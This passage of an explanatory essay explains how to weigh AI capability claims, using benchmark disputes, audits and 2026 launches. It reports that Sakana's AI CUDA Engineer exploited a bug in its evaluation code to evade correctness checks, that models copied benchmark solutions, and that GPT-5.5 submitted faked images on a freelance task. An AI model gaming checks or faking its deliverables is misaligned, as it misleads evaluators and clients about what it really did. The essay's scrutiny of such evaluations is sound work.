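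Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently. LMArena instead planned that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of the noise, but readers still won't see how the other versions scored. Many of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but LMArena did not dispute that private testing took place.

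### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels. Kernels are small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices on Nvidia's graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reported the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code.

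Users soon tested it, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. The newsletter Import AI (2025) explained that the system had found a memory bug in the evaluation code, which in some cases let kernels avoid the check for correct answers. This is a common danger when software tries many programs and keeps those with the best scores, because a program that exploits a bug in the test can score as well as one that is really fast.

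Sakana apologised and said it would revise the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, expected the real gains to be closer to 10–100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that in the company's follow-up paper, the overall speed-up on 200 tasks fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times after the researchers dealt with the loopholes.

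Outside tests overturned the claim of 10 to 100 times speed-ups, though the system can speed up some programs. *EvoEngineer* (2025) timed the kernels that Sakana had released and found a median speed of 0.82 times the original, so the typical kernel was slower. It then tested its own version of the system with the bug fixed and found a median speed-up of 1.10 times, or 2.94 times on the 49 tasks where the system helped at all.

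### Google's chip-design paper

A replication is harder to judge when the two sides disagree about what should be replicated. In June 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large components on a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. The system learns by trial and error, and the main idea was that practice on earlier chips, called pre-training, would make it better at new ones.

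Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the unreleased parts of Google's system and tested it on public chip designs. In 2023 the group reported that simulated annealing, a decades-old method based on random changes, often did better, and that commercial software was much faster. Igor Markov, who worked for the chip-software company Synopsys, reached similar conclusions, as had a group inside Google in a paper that the company declined to publish.

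In 2024, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that Kahng's group had not pre-trained the system, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested older kinds of chip. The critics answered that they could not reproduce the original pre-training because it had used Google's confidential chip designs. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023, investigated, and removed the warning a year later when it published an addendum from Google.

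Google is right that testing the method without pre-training is unfair, since pre-training is supposed to be its main advantage. But critics cannot be expected to use data that Google has not released, and their results show that the system may be a poor choice for someone without a pre-trained model. Google has also pointed out that it used the layouts in several generations of its own AI chips. This shows that the method is good enough for real products, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

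The claim is unresolved, but a contest like CASP could settle it. Outsiders would choose new chip designs, each side would run its own method on them with the same amount of computation, and the outsiders would measure the finished layouts.

### How tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems taken from open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether its fix works.

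OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a specific function name that was not in the problem's description.

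That is 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. But models sometimes solved problems that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, including its own, each could recall details of some problems or their official solutions from training. Faulty tests lowered scores and exposure in training raised them, and nobody can tell from the score alone how far the two errors cancel out.

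OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Automated agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27.4% broken, and human engineers found 34.1%. An earlier outside audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

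The best model had passed 80.3% of those tasks. If only 66–73% of them are sound, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 8–14% of the whole test. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which had already led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

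Outsiders' own tests also contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Scores rose across the board, but the rankings stayed similar (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The errors had made GPT-5.5 look much weaker than it was. Its score on the hardest problems rose from about 35% to 72.5% after the correction, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026).

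### Company and outside figures in 2026

OpenAI changed several scores in its September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra after posting it. Forlini compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that scores on most tests vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates.

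The changes look less dramatic when counted in problems. The hardest set now has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points. Astra's score corresponds to solving 40 of them, and Fable's three scores to solving 36, 32 and 34. Outsiders cannot check the hallucination rate this way because it comes from an internal test. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had not even published the number of questions.

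The gap between company and outside figures depends mainly on whether both used the same conditions.

| Model and test | Company's figure | Outsiders' figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath (2024–25) | Over 25% | About 10%, for the released model | Company at least 15 points higher |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | Published by OpenAI | Reproduced with OpenAI's own coding agent | Little or none |
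| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, powerful harness | 99.99% | 99.9% | Company 0.1 points higher |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 99.99% | 63% | Company 37 points higher |

The GPT-5.4 result comes from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS used OpenAI's published figures to confirm that its own set-up worked, so the match is slightly weaker evidence than a test designed to challenge those figures. None of these gaps suggests that OpenAI invented a score. The two large gaps appeared when outsiders used a different model or different tools, and OpenAI's figure was higher both times.

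Outsiders can also add tests that a company left out of its headline. OpenAI's announcement emphasised mathematics, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* also reports that Astra leads there. But Astra scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Even Astra's 97.6% in mathematics, which nobody has shown to be inflated, is easy to misread. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and a model has to supply only the answer, not a proof. Sometimes a model can take a shortcut, as GPT-5.4 Pro apparently did when it solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argued that people who cannot see the problems cannot tell whether a higher score reflects deeper reasoning or just more problems that turned out to be easy for an AI.

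Two days before Astra's launch, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of research ability made up of 68 unsolved Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom considered important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and has to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%), and the four other models solved none.

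Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI reported the extra solutions but kept the official score at 3%. It also disclosed that 172 attempts on other problems had failed.

The 3% may understate how many of these problems Astra could solve in ordinary mathematical language, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An earlier OpenAI proof about another Erdős problem was 18 pages long, and its Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

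## How to read an AI capability announcement

Few readers can rerun a benchmark or build a protein, but they can often work out how much of an announcement to believe by asking six questions:

1. What exactly does the company claim, in the paper and in the headline?
2. Who can check the claim, and at what cost?
3. How many attempts did the company make, and who chose the ones it shows?
4. What did the company compare its result with, and was that the best available?
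5. What did people contribute?
6. What result would the company have kept to itself?

Readers usually have to guess the last answer, but a rough guess is enough. Two announcements from November 2026, one about proteins and one about office work, make good test cases.

### GPT-6's protein designs

On 24 November, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins. The post, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, came with a preprint containing laboratory results for five targets, all human proteins involved in disease.

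In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of a target protein and designed the shape of a small protein that might bind to it. For one target, it proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would fit that way. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava, a protein company, tested 322 designs in the laboratory and found evidence that 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

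OpenAI's claim was broader than this experiment. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models design both shapes and sequences "without calling specialized biology models to generate those designs". The GPT-6 models did work on sequences in a second experiment, where they rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. But redesigning part of an antibody is easier than inventing a binder, so the 70% is not comparable with the 11%. As oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) points out, the work does not demonstrate design from start to finish.

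The evidence for the preprint's subtitle, *Beyond Specialized Models*, comes mostly from computer tests. On MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool. Outsiders cannot use the internal model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In an earlier post about a protein model it had built with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI wrote that computer-only tests in this field "are often of limited value".

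Some press coverage blurred the distinction further. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) described the laboratory work as a campaign "without a specialised biology model in the loop", but also noted that specialist tools had handled key steps.

### What an 11% hit rate is worth

In any search through a large pool, an 11% success rate can be good enough if each attempt is cheap. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 90% chance of finding at least one binder. If making and testing a design cost $200 (an invented figure), the search would cost $4,000. A tool with a 19% success rate would need 11 designs, or $2,200, for the same chance, a saving that would matter little to most drug developers.

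However, the average combines very different success rates across targets. Oaoage lists 18 binders for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs per target, the success rates range from 1.6% to 28%. At the lowest rate, a 90% chance of finding a binder would require testing about 150 designs. The single hit for TrkA is also weak evidence of success on that target. If the laboratory test wrongly reported binding for 1% of designs that don't bind, 64 such designs would have a nearly even chance of producing at least one false hit.

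The 10.9% is also the combined result of GPT-6.2 and the specialised models. The filter rejected some designs before laboratory testing, so the share of GPT-6.2's raw designs that would bind could be much lower. To measure GPT-6.2's own contribution, OpenAI could run shapes from another source through the same sequence and filtering tools and see how many of the resulting proteins bind.

Existing tools have done better, as far as anyone can compare them. 凤凰网科技 cites a 19% success rate from the original RFdiffusion paper. That paper's five targets included three of OpenAI's (PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA), for which GPT-6.2 produced only nine binders in total. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and is not the strongest existing tool. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported success rates between 9% and 88% for its AlphaProteo system on seven targets, including all five of OpenAI's. Biohub, a research organisation,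 has since used its specialised ESMFold2 system to design binders for five targets in cancer and immunology. Laboratories use different tests and thresholds for binding, so only a trial of all these systems in one laboratory could rank them fairly.

OpenAI published an unflattering rate and admitted that specialised models helped, which makes the laboratory figures easier to believe. The narrow claim that GPT-6.2 can contribute useful shapes to a protein-design process is probably true. Another laboratory could test this claim fairly cheaply with the sequences, but until one does, the claim doesn't count as having held up.

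Even a confirmed binder needs much more testing before it can become a medicine. It might stick to other proteins, break down in the blood, provoke the immune system or bind the target without changing what the target does. Oaoage leaves specificity, stability, biological activity and safety to later tests. Clinical trials come after those, and most drugs fail them. Drugs against PD-L1, VEGF-A and IL-17A are already on sale, so a new one would also need some advantage over them.

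### Claude Fable 5.2 and freelance work

Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model scored 41.3% at high effort on the Remote Labor Index. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced this test in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%.

The index consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human graders compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The score is the share of projects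 that pass, so 41.3% means that 99 of the 240 passed.

Who ran and graded a test matters as much as the score. A figure in a launch post can come from the company's own run or from the makers of the benchmark, in this case the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which keep public leaderboards. In July 2026 the Center tried replacing its human graders with AI. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

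If the 41.3% came from AI graders with the same bias, human graders would have accepted only about 14–17% of the projects. This is a reason to find out who graded the work, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic used AI graders.

| Agent | Score | Figure published by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | Index's makers |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
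| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 | About 21% each | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An early Fable 5 score of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The Center disclosed that the score would still have been 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 missing projects.

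Comparing 41.3% with 2.5% mixes better models with better working conditions. According to The Decoder, each agent in the July set-up had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. People designed this system but did not help with individual projects. If all three models in Anthropic's table worked under the same conditions, it is fairer to compare Fable 5.2 with the other two, which scored 21%. The gap of 20 points is about five times its standard error, so chance variation across 240 projects doesn't explain it. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month, so even this comparison soon became dated.

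The cost of an attempt matters too. In July, Fable 5's spending limit was $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models. At a 15.8% success rate, spending the full $150 every time would cost about $950 per accepted project, more than the average project's value of roughly $600. At a 41.3% success rate, the same spending would cost about $360 per accepted project. A client would also have to pay someone to check the work, because the agent delivers unacceptable projects too.

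The index covers self-contained freelance projects, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of all jobs. Employees also have to work out what needs doing and deal with colleagues. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none of them, including Fable 5.2, met the standard it expects of its employees. This test used different work and a different standard from the one behind Anthropic's figure, so the two results don't contradict each other. Epoch's result probably matters more to an employer than to a client buying a single animation.

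Anthropic could also have left the index out of its post if Fable 5.2 had scored badly on it, so the 41.3% may be accurate and still come from one of the model's stronger areas.

### How far an announcement should change a reader's mind

The odds calculation for repeated drug tests was an example of Bayes' rule, which also shows how much an announcement is worth as evidence, apart from any data that come with it:

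**odds after = odds before × (chance of the announcement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the announcement if it is false)**

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) that a company's AI has some new ability. If the AI has it, the company would announce it 95% of the time. But the ability is vague and nobody outside the company can test it, so the company would announce it 80% of the time even if the AI did not have it. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, and the reader's estimate should rise from 30% to only 34%.

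If an outsider could expose a false claim within a day, the company would check more carefully and fear embarrassment, so it might announce a false claim only 5% of the time. The odds that the claim is true would then rise by a factor of 19, which takes the reader's probability from 30% to 89%. If outsiders would find nine out of ten such errors within a week, and a week passes without anyone finding one, the probability rises to about 99%. In the first example, a week of silence wouldn't change the probability, because nobody could check.

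The percentages are invented, but the reader's conclusion depends mainly on the ratio between them, which is how much more likely the announcement would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A company's enthusiasm barely affects this ratio, because the company would be enthusiastic either way.

Anthropic's 41.3% is close to the second example if the index's makers graded the work, because they could contradict a wrong figure almost at once. If Anthropic graded it privately, the announcement is weaker evidence, but still better than a vague claim, because the makers could later run the released model themselves. The claims in OpenAI's protein announcement need separate calculations. The count of 35 binders is specific, and another laboratory could show it to be wrong. The claim that a general model has moved "beyond" specialised ones is so loose that OpenAI could nearly always find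 a favourable comparison.

### True claims from interested sources

Readers can also be too sceptical. By the same formula, an announcement should lower a reader's confidence only if the company was more likely to make it when the claim was false than when it was true, which is rare. An announcement from an interested source should usually raise confidence slightly. Anyone who had rejected AI companies' mathematics on principle would have been wrong about the main proofs of 2026, which outsiders could check.

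Another mistake is to judge what AI can do by models that companies have since replaced. When the Remote Labor Index appeared, Futurism called the results "damning" and reported earnings of $1,810 out of a possible $143,991. That was a fair verdict on the agents of October 2025, but by July 2026 the index's human graders had recorded a score six times the original 2.5%.

Independent tests take time, so the latest result often covers an older model than the one a company is announcing. Readers can allow for this by looking at the trend. The record on the index doubled about every three months between October 2025 and July 2026. At that pace it would have reached roughly 38% by 9 November, so Anthropic's 41.3% was much less surprising than it seems when compared with 2.5%. Better tools and larger budgets caused part of the earlier rise, and no percentage can keep doubling for long, but the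 projection was a better starting point than the launch score or the July score.
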